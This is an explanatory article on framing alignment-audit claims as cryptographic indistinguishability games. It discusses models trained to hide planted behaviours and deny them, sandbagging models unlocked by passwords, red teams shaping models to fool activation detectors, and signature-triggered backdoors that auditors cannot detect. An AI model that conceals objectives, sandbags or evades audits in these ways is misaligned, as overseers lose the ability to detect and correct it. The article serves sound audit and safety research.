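# Cryptographic indistinguishability games as a standard for audit claims about AI models

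## What is an indistinguishability game?

Before releasing a large AI model, a developer may run an alignment audit, which is a search for behaviour that nobody intended or that the model conceals. The auditors might conclude that "this audit would detect a hidden objective", meaning a goal that a model pursues but does not disclose when asked. Cryptographers have worked since the early 1980s on making such claims precise, and their standard tool is the indistinguishability game. In this game, a referee secretly tosses a coin and gives a player information that depends on the result. The player, who has stated powers, uses this information to guess the result, and the player's success rate measures how much this information reveals about the toss.

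The audit claim, as worded, does not specify which models the audit would catch, who did the hiding and how hard they tried, what the auditor could examine, how many resources the search used, or how often the audit would accuse a harmless model. These details can greatly affect the result. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and could write 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of its own before making ten guesses at the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 58% of runs with its best tool. With the same tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool gave hardly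 any benefit on models that had learned from demonstrations and then gone through the tougher of two kinds of training against confession. Because all 56 models have a planted behaviour, these figures do not include a false alarm rate.

Models built for this purpose are called model organisms. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes them as language models deliberately finetuned to exhibit specific behaviours. The experimenter knows the right answer and can therefore score the auditor. The scores carry over to real models only if the organisms resemble them, and the paper gives reason to doubt that they always do. It found that two organisms could show the same planted behaviour equally often while one had lost the ability to hold an ordinary conversation.

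### The encryption game

The game began as a definition of what an encryption scheme is for. Encryption turns a readable message into a ciphertext that only the holder of a secret key can turn back. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, imagined two opponents of such a scheme, a "message-finder" who looks for a promising pair of messages and a "line-tapper" who tries to tell their ciphertexts apart. Later versions merge the two into a single attacker:

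1. The referee, whom cryptographers call the challenger, generates a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting, and publishes the first.
2. The attacker names two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The referee tosses a fair coin b, which comes up 0 or 1, and encrypts the message m_b.
4. The attacker sees the ciphertext and guesses b.

Letting the attacker choose the messages makes the game cover many kinds of leak, even though a real eavesdropper can seldom choose them. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) compares weak encryption to a handkerchief over the face, which hides a person's identity from strangers, though perhaps not from their mother, and leaves their height and hair colour visible to everyone. Suppose a ciphertext reveals one small fact about the message, such as whether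 it is odd or even when its bits are read as a number. *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a teaching handout from UNC Greensboro, points out that "attack" is odd and "retreat" is even. An attacker who can read that property from the ciphertext can choose those two messages, tell which one was encrypted, and win every time.

Goldwasser and Micali proved the converse: if no efficient attacker can win the two-message game, then anything that can be efficiently computed about a message from its ciphertext can also be computed without it. They called this semantic security. It means that showing attackers can't win a game with a single yes-or-no guess is enough to show that eavesdroppers can't efficiently learn anything else about the message from its ciphertext.

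More obvious definitions of security allow insecure schemes. For example, Albrecht's lecture slides *Definitions!* give a scheme that satisfies "the attacker does not learn the key" by ignoring the key and sending the message unencrypted.

### Advantage

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time, so a raw success rate flatters. Cryptographers report the advantage instead:

Adv = |Pr[says 1 | b=1] − Pr[says 1 | b=0]|

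The first term is how often the attacker answers "1" when 1 is correct, and the second is how often it answers "1" when 0 is correct. If b=1 stands for a model with a planted behaviour and b=0 for a benign one, these terms are the true positive rate and the false positive rate of an audit. An auditor that flags every model has a rate of 1 for both, so its advantage is 1 − 1 = 0.

With a fair coin, advantage and accuracy carry the same information. Write p₁ and p₀ for the two probabilities. The attacker is correct when it says 1 and b=1, or says 0 and b=0, so

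Pr[correct] = ½·p₁ + ½·(1 − p₀) = ½ + ½·(p₁ − p₀)

and therefore Adv = |2·Pr[correct] − 1|. Someone who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2. Quite different habits can lie behind that number. An attacker that says "1" in 70% of the games where b=1 and in 50% of those where b=0 is right 60% of the time, and so is one that says "1" in 20% of the former and never in the latter.

The absolute value is there because a reliably wrong attacker is still useful, since whoever runs one that loses 90% of its games can reverse its answers and win 90% of them. Some sources, including UNC Greensboro, define advantage as |Pr[correct] − ½|, which halves every figure, so the 0.2 above becomes 0.1. It helps to check which definition a work uses.

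Wang and colleagues apply the same standard to model organisms. They gave a language model a balanced set of passages of written reasoning on maths problems and had it judge whether each came from the organism or the unmodified model. They count an organism as natural in this respect when the judge's accuracy stays near 50%.

### What the attacker may see and spend

An attacker's advantage means little unless we know what the attacker had to work with, including what it could query. Cryptographers model each thing it can query as an oracle, a black box that answers one kind of question. For example, an encryption oracle returns the ciphertext of any message the attacker submits, without revealing the key.

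Even an attacker that can only have messages encrypted can defeat any scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker submits m₀ to the oracle, compares the result with the referee's ciphertext, and learns for certain how the coin landed. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, gives the example of ballots: if encryption involved no randomness, anyone could encrypt each candidate's name and look for matches. The word "probabilistic" in Goldwasser and Micali's title refers to their scheme's use of randomness during encryption, which gives each message a great many possible ciphertexts. An attacker that can also have ciphertexts decrypted is stronger still, and such attacks later led the field to adopt stricter games.

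The other part is the attacker's effort. No scheme with a short reusable key can reduce the attacker's advantage to exactly zero, because an attacker can guess a key at random, test it with a few oracle queries, and decrypt if it is right. Against a 128-bit key, this gives an advantage of about 2⁻¹²⁸. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key and win outright. A workable definition therefore has to allow tiny advantages and consider only attackers with limited time.

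The traditional definitions of "efficient" and "negligible" describe what happens as a security parameter n grows. This parameter, usually the length of the key, sets the size of the scheme. An attacker is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰, and it may make random choices. An advantage ε(n) is negligible if, for every c > 0, ε(n) < 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n³ is not. Albrecht justifies this threshold by showing that an efficient attacker's overall chance of success stays negligible even after repeated attempts. An attacker who tries m times, with a chance of at most p each time, succeeds with probability at most m·p, which is negligible if m is polynomial in n and p is negligible.

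Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has only negligible advantage in telling samples of one from samples of the other. They are statistically indistinguishable if the same holds for every algorithm, however long it runs. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) gives an example that shows how large the gap between the two notions is. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string meant to look random to efficient algorithms. If it stretches 100 bits to 200, it can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. A distinguisher that tries every seed and checks whether any of them produces the string it was given has an advantage of at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the generator's output is statistically very far from random.

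However, compiling the list takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Albrecht estimates that this is roughly what all the ARM processors made up to 2020 could do together in a century at two gigahertz. An efficient distinguisher may therefore still have no usable advantage. Most of modern cryptography relies on this difference between the evidence that exists and the evidence anyone can find in time.

### Proof by reduction

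A claim that a scheme is secure covers every efficient attacker, including those nobody has thought of yet, so playing the game cannot establish it, however many attackers lose. Cryptographers instead use a reduction, in which they show how to turn any successful attacker into an algorithm for a problem they believe to be hard. Auditors have an easier task because they claim that one particular guesser wins, and trials can support that claim.

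Goldwasser and Micali based their encryption scheme on a problem that Gauss discussed in 1801. It involves a number N, the product of two large primes. Some numbers are squares modulo N, meaning that each is the remainder when some square is divided by N. A quick test rules out half of the candidates as non-squares. Half of the rest are squares, and Goldwasser and Micali assumed that no efficient method can identify them without the primes. To encrypt a 0, the sender squares a random number modulo N. To encrypt a 1, the sender also multiplies the result by a fixed, public non-square that passes the quick test. The receiver knows the primes and can tell the squares from the non-squares.

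For a one-bit message the reduction is immediate, because telling an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 means telling squares from non-squares. For longer messages, suppose the attacker names two 100-bit messages that differ in every bit, and answers "1" on 40% of encryptions of the first and 60% of encryptions of the second, an advantage of 0.2. Flipping one bit at a time turns the first message into the second in 100 steps. The rate of "1" answers rises from 40% to 60% over those steps, so at least one step must raise it by 0.002 or more, and one can find such a step by sampling. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit. To test whether a number is a square, one puts it in that bit's position, fills the other 99 positions with encryptions of the bits the two messages share, and gives the result to the attacker. The attacker's answer then predicts, slightly better than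 chance, whether the number is a square. An efficient attacker on the encryption scheme would thus yield an efficient method for Gauss's problem, which the assumption rules out.

The conclusion is only as good as the assumption behind it. According to UNC Greensboro, the only scheme that needs no assumption is the one-time pad, which uses up a fresh random key as long as the message. For a cipher that reuses a short key, a proof of security without any assumption would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Reductions let cryptographers focus their doubts and their best attacks on a handful of well-studied problems instead of on every scheme separately.

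### Limits and numbers

Definitions built on polynomials and negligible functions are called asymptotic. They describe what happens as n grows without end, and guarantee nothing definite about any one value of n. This makes them hard to apply to something that has only one size. DES, an old standard cipher, has 56-bit keys and no security parameter, so trying every key takes a fixed number of steps. The attack therefore counts as "efficient" however large that number is, which makes the label useless here.

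Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, recalls how he and Mihir Bellare came to drop the limits. In their approach, concrete security, a result gives the attacker's running time, number of queries and advantage as plain numbers. His example is CBC-MAC, which uses a block cipher to compute a tag showing who sent a message. If an attacker sees tags for q messages of m blocks each, with n bits per block, its chance of forging a tag exceeds its chance of breaking the cipher by at most 2m²q²/2ⁿ. For a billion messages (about 2³⁰) of one kilobyte (2⁶ blocks) and a 128-bit cipher, this bound is 2⁷³/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁵⁵.

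A security claim has to state all its numbers together. Albrecht observes that if a scheme promised only that nobody succeeds *for certain* in fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps, a fast attack that works a third of the time would be compatible with the promise. Stating the numbers also shows differences that asymptotic analysis hides. The 100-message argument above cut the advantage from 0.2 to 0.002, a loss that asymptotic analysis ignores but that matters a great deal when choosing a key length. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) compared four definitions of secure encryption that are equivalent up to polynomial factors. They could rank some as stronger than others by measuring how much security is lost in reductions between them.

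As Rogaway explains, a concrete-security definition is a table of attackers' resources and the advantages they achieve. It sets no threshold for calling a scheme "secure", so the user decides what is tolerable. Concrete security suits audits better than asymptotic security because a trained language model, like DES, is a single finite object with no security parameter that can grow to infinity.

### Why cryptographers adopted such definitions

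Rogaway writes that before 1982, cryptography consisted of schemes and attacks, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. This way of judging schemes faded slowly. When he looked into Kerberos, a widely used login protocol from MIT, he found a four-act play among its documents. In the play, a developer called Athena proposes a design, Euripides finds flaws in it, and Athena tries again until Euripides has no more complaints. Rogaway objected that nobody had written down what the protocol was supposed to achieve, so it was unclear how much Euripides' failure to find more flaws showed about its security.

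Definitions followed by proofs changed that, and by his count about half of academic work in cryptography now takes this form. Goldwasser and Micali shared the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, largely for starting this approach. *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026), from a course at MIT, proposes the same order of work for questions of trust in AI models: define the task, model the adversary, define what a trustworthy solution is, and only then build one or prove that none can exist. Proofs about large neural networks may be slow to arrive, but Rogaway holds that a definition can be useful without theorems, because people who share one at least know what they disagree about.

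## How would an audit claim be written as a game?

AI security research already uses games with a hidden coin toss. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), a test suite for AI agents that read documents and use tools, the coin decides whether an agent receives an ordinary document or one with an attacker's instruction hidden in it. In *SoK* (2022), Salem, Cherubin and colleagues surveyed games about privacy. In the best known, the referee trains a model on a set of records, then shows the attacker the model and one record. The attacker has to say whether the record was in the training set. Salem and colleagues found many versions of this game in the literature, with small differences that could substantially change the results.

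Claims about hidden objectives are harder to write as a game than claims about documents or records, because someone first has to build a model with a hidden objective.

### Hubinger's auditing game

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, described such a game with three players in 2021. A judge writes down how a language model ought to behave, for instance that it should continue a text as an average internet user would. An attacker produces a model that secretly departs from this, by training a new model, finetuning an existing one or editing the weights by hand. The auditor can run the model and inspect its internals, but does not see the training data or the model before the change. The auditor then describes what is wrong, and the judge scores how well the description matches what the attacker did.

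The attacker looks for the worst departure from the judge's specification that the auditor will miss. Only the specification limits what counts as a departure, and that limit is loose. One reader objected that every language model fails such a specification in millions of ways. An auditor might correctly report that the model is confused about the sizes of paperclips and staples, even though the attacker didn't cause that confusion. Hubinger mainly answered that the attacker should have to plant a fault larger than any the model already had. The judge could also give the auditor a normal model for comparison, which the auditor could sample from but not inspect internally, or require auditors to find the planted fault and no other.

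These remedies help an auditor find the right fault in a model that has one. But every model in Hubinger's game has a fault, so the game doesn't measure how often the auditor would report a fault in a model that has none.

### The full game

Adding a coin and a supply of clean models closes this gap:

1. The referee draws a clean model from the benign reference distribution, and a behaviour from an agreed list.
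2. The red team receives both. Within its budget, it changes the model so that the model has the behaviour and conceals it.
3. The referee checks that the changed model obeys the rules. If it does not, the round counts as a correct detection.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin b. If b=1, the auditor receives the changed model. If b=0, the auditor receives another clean model from the same distribution.
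5. The auditor examines the model, with the access and budget that the rules allow, and answers "hidden" or "clean".
6. After many rounds, the referee subtracts the false positive rate from the true positive rate. The difference is the advantage, Adv(A, R), of auditor A against red team R.

The coin, the rule about invalid models and the random choice of what to hide come from *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). Its game concerns simple functions that answer 0 or 1. An attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and may change at most a fraction ε of its answers overall. A detector then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The detector therefore judges one input at a time, as a monitor would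 while a model is in use, whereas an auditor has to judge the model before anyone has found the trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose the monitor's task because other researchers had proved that the auditor's can be impossible. The list of behaviours, the separate budget for the red team and the combination of all these parts are additions to the published games.

### Choosing the clean models

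The encryption game needs no separate definition of "ordinary", because both ciphertexts come from the same scheme. In an audit, however, the choice of clean models can decide the result. If every clean model came straight from the developer and every other model had extra training, an auditor could win by noticing it, without learning anything about hidden objectives.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Their game tests whether auditors can spot sandbagging, which means performing below one's true ability on an evaluation. The red team also built the benign models and was allowed to give them harmless oddities. One overused double negatives, and another sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. A third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it appeared to have far more parameters than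 it used.

Salem and colleagues distinguish three ways of choosing what a player must judge, which also apply to clean models. The game measures the average case if the model is drawn at random, a single case if it is named in advance, and the worst case if the opponent chooses it. An auditor's false positive rate may be much lower on randomly drawn models than on clean models that a red team has designed to fool the auditor, so an audit claim has to state which of the two rates it gives.

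Someone must also vouch that the clean models are clean. Taylor and colleagues required benign models to score within five percentage points of the models they were made from. They explain that nobody can reliably verify that a model has lost an ability, so a larger drop might be sandbagging that the red team had created by accident. They left out some combinations of model and task for this reason. The problem is worse for hidden objectives because auditors have no reliable test for their absence, so in practice "clean" can only mean that nobody planted anything on purpose.

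### Rules, access and score

A red team also needs rules, or it could claim to have hidden a behaviour that never occurs. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when given a password, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. The password could not contain any help with the task, so the improvement showed that the model already had the ability.

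Salem and colleagues describe a range of settings for the auditor's access. A white-box player receives the model itself. A black-box player receives an oracle that returns the model's answers, and the referee can enforce a budget by having the oracle stop answering after N queries. Grey-box players are in between, and might know the architecture or the public model from which a developer made the suspect one. Most of the privacy games they surveyed set no explicit limit on the attacker's resources. That is cautious when the player is an attacker, because a scheme that resists unlimited attackers also resists limited ones. It would be risky when the player is an auditor, because a method that succeeds with unlimited resources may fail in a two-week audit.

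Taylor and colleagues set their auditors' budget in working time. In the first phase of the main game, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, write prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to sixteen worked examples per evaluation. They could compare each suspect model with a weaker model they knew to be benign, but not with the other suspect models, because a real auditor would usually have only one suspect model.

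Their game had no coin toss. The red team supplied two sandbagging and three benign models, and the auditors stated how confident they were that each was sandbagging. To win, the auditors had to state at least 90% confidence for every sandbagging model and at most 50% for every benign one, and support each accusation with evidence that the referee found legible. This standard is demanding, but the game yields only one result for five models. Taylor and colleagues say their games are too small to give detection rates. With a coin toss for each model, every verdict adds to an estimate of the two rates.

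How results are combined also matters, because an average can mask a failure. *AgentSecBench* contains three games and can report their average in a compact table, but it treats the separate results as the ones that matter for security. Results against different red teams also need to be kept separate. An auditor with an advantage of 0.9 against four red teams and 0 against a fifth averages 0.72, but anyone with something to hide would copy the fifth team's methods, against which the auditor does no better than chance.

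### Wins that should not count

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem common to all such games, that some ways of winning are worthless. Its framework treats chatbots, classifiers and agents as an "AIOracle", a system with a learning phase, which turns data into a model, and an inference phase, which turns a prompt and its context into a result. A rule φ determines which results are correct, useful and harmless. The attacker has a list of permissions, such as seeing the model, tampering with its training data, or adding text to the context. The attacker chooses a prompt and wins if the result violates φ.

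An attacker who may rewrite all the training data can teach the model that elephants fly and then ask whether they do. The model's wrong answer shows nothing about its security. Villa and colleagues therefore add a second rule, ψ, which inspects the record of the game and cancels such trivial wins. They say what information ψ should depend on, but leave the rule itself to be defined for each application.

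They also subtract the errors that the model makes anyway. They call a system p-complete if it gives an acceptable result with probability at least p when the prompt comes from someone who has not seen the model and cannot interfere with it. The attacker's advantage is then

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

If a model fails on 4% of ordinary prompts and an attacker can make it fail on 30%, the advantage is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. In an audit, the false positive rate is the baseline to subtract, like the 4% here.

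The AIOracle game measures how far an attacker can push a model into bad behaviour, so it cannot replace an audit game. Its referee also depends on φ, which Villa and colleagues concede no program can compute, because people disagree about what is useful or harmful. The audit game partly avoids this problem because its referee knows how the coin fell and can score a verdict of "hidden" or "clean" without a theory of good behaviour. Checking the red team's model in step 3 still takes some judgement.

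Auditors can also win trivially. They might recognise the original model behind a suspect one and compare the two, which Taylor and colleagues forbade. A subtler way to win is to have the answer memorised. Salem and colleagues point out that if the fixed parameters of a game determine the right guess, then a statement about all possible players also covers one who has that guess written down in advance. Such a player trivially refutes the claim that no attacker can win. An audit claims instead that some auditor can win, which is trivially true for any fixed collection of models because one possible auditor is a list of the right answers. The referee must therefore draw the behaviours and toss the coins after the audit method is final.

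The red team can also cheat if it learns the trigger before choosing the original function. Christiano and colleagues give an example with functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. The attacker chooses an original that answers 1 on the trigger, then makes the "backdoored" version by moving the 1 to a random place. Whether the detector is given the original or the "backdoored" version, it sees a function whose 1 is in a random place and an input that looks unrelated to it, so it can't do better than guess. The attacker has actually removed a backdoor and presented the repaired function as the damaged one. Step 1 of the audit game prevents this by having the referee choose the clean model. A game in which the red team also builds the decoys, like that of Taylor and colleagues, needs other rules to keep the two kinds of model distinct.

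### The distinguisher changes sides

In the encryption game, the distinguisher is the attacker, and the designer of the scheme hopes that it fails. An audit reverses these roles. The distinguisher is now the defender and the attacker is whoever has something to hide, so the auditor wants the distinguisher to have a high advantage.

This also changes how large an advantage must be to matter. An advantage of 0.01 is enough to break a modern cipher, but an auditor with that advantage does barely better than guessing. Over a wide range of higher advantages, a planted behaviour is detectable but the audit is still not dependable. A measured advantage of 0.2, for example, refutes the claim that nobody can find the behaviour, but it would be poor support for releasing a model.

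Another difference is that the distinguisher in the encryption game chooses the two messages, while the auditor must work with whatever the red team has built.

Attackers on a cipher can often turn a small advantage into a large one by repetition, but auditors can do this only in some cases. Suppose an auditor never accuses a clean model and catches 20% of the models that have the behaviour. If each run has an independent 20% chance of finding the behaviour, the auditor will catch 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of these models in ten runs. If the method instead always works on a fifth of them and never on the rest, the auditor will still catch only 20%. The advantage from a single run is 0.2 in both cases, so an audit report should also give the results of repeated runs on the same model.

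### The order of the quantifiers

With 𝓡 as the class of red teams that the rules and budget allow, "this audit works" becomes

∃A ∀R ∈ 𝓡: Adv(A, R) ≥ δ

or, in words, there is one auditor A whose advantage is at least δ against every red team R in the class. "This behaviour is undetectable" becomes

∃R ∀A: Adv(A, R) ≤ ε

which means that one red team keeps every efficient auditor's advantage below some tiny ε.

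The claim that an audit works and the claim that a behaviour is undetectable can both be false. If no audit works, each auditor loses to some red team, but it may be a different team for each auditor. Suppose there are two detection methods and two red teams. Each method catches 90% of a different team's models and none of the other's, and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Neither method works against both teams, and neither team has an undetectable behaviour, because one of the methods catches it. An auditor could run both methods and answer "hidden" if either flags the model. That auditor would catch at least 90% of each team's models and wrongly flag at most 10% of clean ones, for an advantage of at least 0.8.

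With twenty red teams and twenty such methods, the remedy makes the audit twenty times as much work. If the false alarms are independent, the audit also wrongly flags 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of clean models, and the advantage falls to about 0.3. The claim that for every red team some auditor would succeed is therefore much weaker than the claim that one auditor would succeed against them all. A collection of papers whose methods each detect a different planted behaviour supports only the weaker claim.

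Christiano and colleagues spell out the order of choices in their game. A single detection strategy must win with probability at least 1 − δ for every input distribution and original function. This probability is an average over random triggers, and the attacker may choose the worst backdoored function for each trigger. The trigger is drawn after the attacker chooses the distribution and original function but before the attacker chooses the backdoored function, and this order rules out the trick with the repaired function.

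The words "every red team" also limit what experiments can show. A single red team that beats the auditor refutes the claim, but defeating many doesn't prove it, because trials cover only the teams that played, as with attackers on a cipher. To extend the result to other teams, auditors would need an argument that the teams they faced were about as good as any in the class.

### When the red team knows the method

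Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer, held that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, stated the same principle as "the enemy knows the system". For an audit, this means assuming that the red team has read the audit plan before it starts work.

A claim about every red team within a budget already covers teams that know the auditor's method. Some team in that class builds the model that defeats the auditor, whether by reading the plan or by luck. Christiano and colleagues state explicitly that their attacker knows the detection strategy, and Hubinger gave the attacker full knowledge of what the auditor had done and planned to do. If the class contains only teams that didn't know the method, the claim is weaker, and the auditor should state that limit.

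Taylor and colleagues took a middle course, letting their red team train models to fool the kind of black-box tests it expected, but not to fool detectors that read a model's activations. This restriction was meant to represent a developer who keeps such detectors out of training. But the red team had seen such detectors raise false alarms over double negatives in other models, so it gave a benign model and a sandbagging one the habit of using double negatives.

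*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) offers evidence that secrecy can help. It studied inputs that attackers design to fool one model and then use against another, and found that a provider can gain by concealing that it has any defence. But this benefit lasts only until the secret leaks, and outsiders cannot check a claim that depends on the secret without risking a leak. An auditor who relies on secrecy can still make an honest claim by listing what the red team must not know.

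Kerckhoffs did allow one secret, the key, which is easy to change. The closest equivalent in an audit is its random choices, such as which prompts to use or which method to run. Suppose the auditor can run only one of the two methods from the earlier example. If the red team knows which one, it uses the behaviour that this method misses, and the auditor catches none of the red team's models with 5% false alarms, for an advantage of −0.05. If the auditor tosses a coin to choose, the red team can know everything except the result, and the auditor still catches 45% of the red team's models with 5% false alarms, for an advantage of 0.40. This works only if no team in the class can evade both methods at once.

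### Deciding, naming and estimating

An auditor asked to "detect a hidden objective" may have to decide whether a model has one, name it, or estimate how much harm it would do. The coin game scores only the first of these tasks.

Naming needs a different baseline. Keeler and Smyth note that the one half in the usual formula belongs to games with a yes-or-no guess. In games that a player wins only by producing something specific, blind guessing should almost never succeed. Salem and colleagues give a formula that covers both. If G is the success rate of a player who has not seen the model, then

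Adv = (Pr[correct] − G) / (1 − G)

With a fair coin, G is ½ and the formula gives the usual advantage. If an auditor knows there are 14 possible behaviours and may name one, G is 1/14, or about 7%. If the auditor may name ten, G rises to 71%. G therefore depends heavily on how many guesses the rules allow and whether the auditor has seen the list.

An auditor can succeed at naming a planted behaviour but fail at deciding whether a model has one. If every planted behaviour is flattery, an auditor who always reports flattery names it correctly every time but cannot tell a planted model from a clean one. An auditor can also decide correctly without being able to name the behaviour. Suppose a model scrambles each input with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, compares the result with a stored value, and behaves differently if they match. An auditor who finds this comparison in the weights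 is right to answer "hidden", but cannot work out which input unlocks the behaviour and may not be able to tell what the behaviour is.

Villa and colleagues make a related distinction between decisional problems, in which a system only has to accept or reject a proposed answer, and computational problems, in which it has to produce the answer. Decisional problems can be easier because the proposed answer acts as a hint. An auditor who has been told that a model may favour one country's interests can write prompts to test for that, whereas an auditor without the tip first has to think of the possibility. A game in which auditors know what to look for, such as one about sandbagging, is therefore easier in this respect than a general search for hidden objectives.

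Judging whether a name is correct can be awkward. Hubinger imagined an attacker who trains a model on text that never mentions transformers, the design behind most language models. The auditor finds that the model knows a good deal about one particular transformer and lacks only the word "transformer". The attacker didn't intend this result, but the auditor has described the model accurately. Hubinger's judge gives the auditor a high score because the attacker made the mistake.

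An estimate of harm requires a frequency and a severity, and a correct verdict of "hidden" provides neither. Estimating harm can also take far more data than noticing the behaviour. According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), if a behaviour appears on one query in 1,000, an auditor who samples queries at random needs about 1,000 of them on average to find it, and around 3,000 for a 95% chance. The paper also gives a sufficient number of samples for estimating the risk in use to within ±r with a detector that reads the model's internals. Even with a perfect detector, this number is 18/r², or 18 million samples for an estimate to within one in 1,000. The bound rests on a general inequality that doesn't account for how rare the behaviour is, and a better method might need far fewer samples.

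An auditor may also estimate something useful without deciding anything. If 3,000 randomly chosen user requests produce no bad behaviour, the rate in ordinary use is probably below one in 1,000, whether or not the model has a trigger that only its maker knows. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer brought every sandbagging model up to its full ability, but sometimes improved benign models too. An evaluator can therefore use this method to measure how capable a model is, but it may give a false alarm when used to test whether the model was holding back.

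Cryptographers would settle such relations by proof. Salem and colleagues did so for five kinds of attack on training data. For each ordered pair, they either proved that security against the first attack implies security against the second, or constructed a system that is secure against the first and completely insecure against the second. The examples of flattery and the scrambled input are counterexamples of this second kind for naming and deciding, so a claim about either task needs its own evidence.

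### One claim with every field filled in

Suppose a developer says that its audit would detect a hidden objective in its next model. The table restates this as a claim that someone could test. All the numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the model has a hidden objective. |
| Benign reference distribution | 200 finetuned versions of the developer's current model, each with a harmless oddity, made by people who have no contact with the auditors. |
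| Planted behaviour | One of 40 objectives, drawn at random. The model must act on it in at least 5% of test scenarios and deny it in at least 95% of direct questions. |
| Class of red teams | Any team of up to four people with 300 working hours and 2,000 hours of GPU time. They may finetune the model but not edit its weights by hand. |
| Red team's knowledge | The full audit plan and its code, but not the auditors' random choices. |
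| Coin | Fair, with a new toss for every model. |
| Auditor's access | Weights, activations and unlimited prompts, but no training data and no further training. |
| Auditor's budget | 80 working hours and 50 million tokens per model. |
| Verdict | "Hidden" or "clean". |
| Score | True positive rate minus false positive rate, separately for each red team. |
| Threshold | An advantage of at least 0.6 against every red team in the class, with at most 5% false positives. |

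Suppose three red teams play 40 rounds each, and the coin gives each team 20 planted and 20 clean models. The auditors flag 18, 17 and 9 of the planted models, and one clean model from each team. Their advantages are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.40. The average of 0.68 is above the threshold, but the claim was about every red team, so the third result counts against it. If further rounds confirm that result, the developer can improve the audit, lower the threshold to 0.4, or exclude the third team's technique from the class. Each option changes the table, so a regulator or customer who reads it can see what the developer gave up.

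## Can hidden behaviour be proved undetectable, or detection guaranteed?

Experiments test only the auditors and red teams that take part, but a theorem can cover every possible auditor or red team. Some theorems show that one red team can defeat every efficient auditor, and others show that one detection method succeeds against every red team. Nearly all of them concern backdoors in classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays inactive until a rare input, called the trigger, activates it.

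### Defining an undetectable backdoor

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but it is much harder to check whether the firm has kept a secret way to get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits.

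Their definition compares Train, the honest training procedure that the bank ordered, with Backdoor, the firm's own procedure, which returns a secret key along with the classifier. A third algorithm, Activate, uses the key to change an input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the classifiers that Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train produces.

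The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, which differ in the auditor's access. In both, Train supplies the benign reference distribution, and the claim has the ∃R ∀A form from the previous section, meaning that a single red team succeeds against every efficient auditor.

This standard is hard for the red team to meet, because an auditor can exploit any difference that an efficient test can detect. If the firm's classifiers were slightly less accurate than honest ones, for example, the auditor could win by measuring accuracy. An undetectable backdoor must therefore leave every efficiently testable property as common among the firm's classifiers as among honest ones.

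### Why a successful auditor would solve a hard problem

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any training procedure can be given a backdoor that black-box auditors cannot detect, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor can therefore tell the two apart only by forging a signature, so winning the game is infeasible if forgery is.

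Even an auditor who can read the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the two classifiers differ. That auditor may still notice the part of the backdoored classifier that checks signatures, and so correctly answer "hidden" without being able to trigger the backdoor.

The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with a single hidden layer of cosine functions. The weights leading into that layer are drawn at random from a normal distribution, and only the output weights are trained. The dishonest firm uses the right data and departs from this procedure only by drawing the random weights from a different distribution.

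Suppose an auditor could tell the resulting backdoored classifiers from honest ones. Then anyone with a batch of numbers from one of the two distributions could use them as first-layer weights, finish training as usual, and give the classifier to the auditor. The classifier would be honest if the numbers came from one distribution and backdoored if they came from the other, so the auditor's verdict would identify the distribution with the same advantage. But earlier work had shown that telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently, and they base new encryption methods on that belief.

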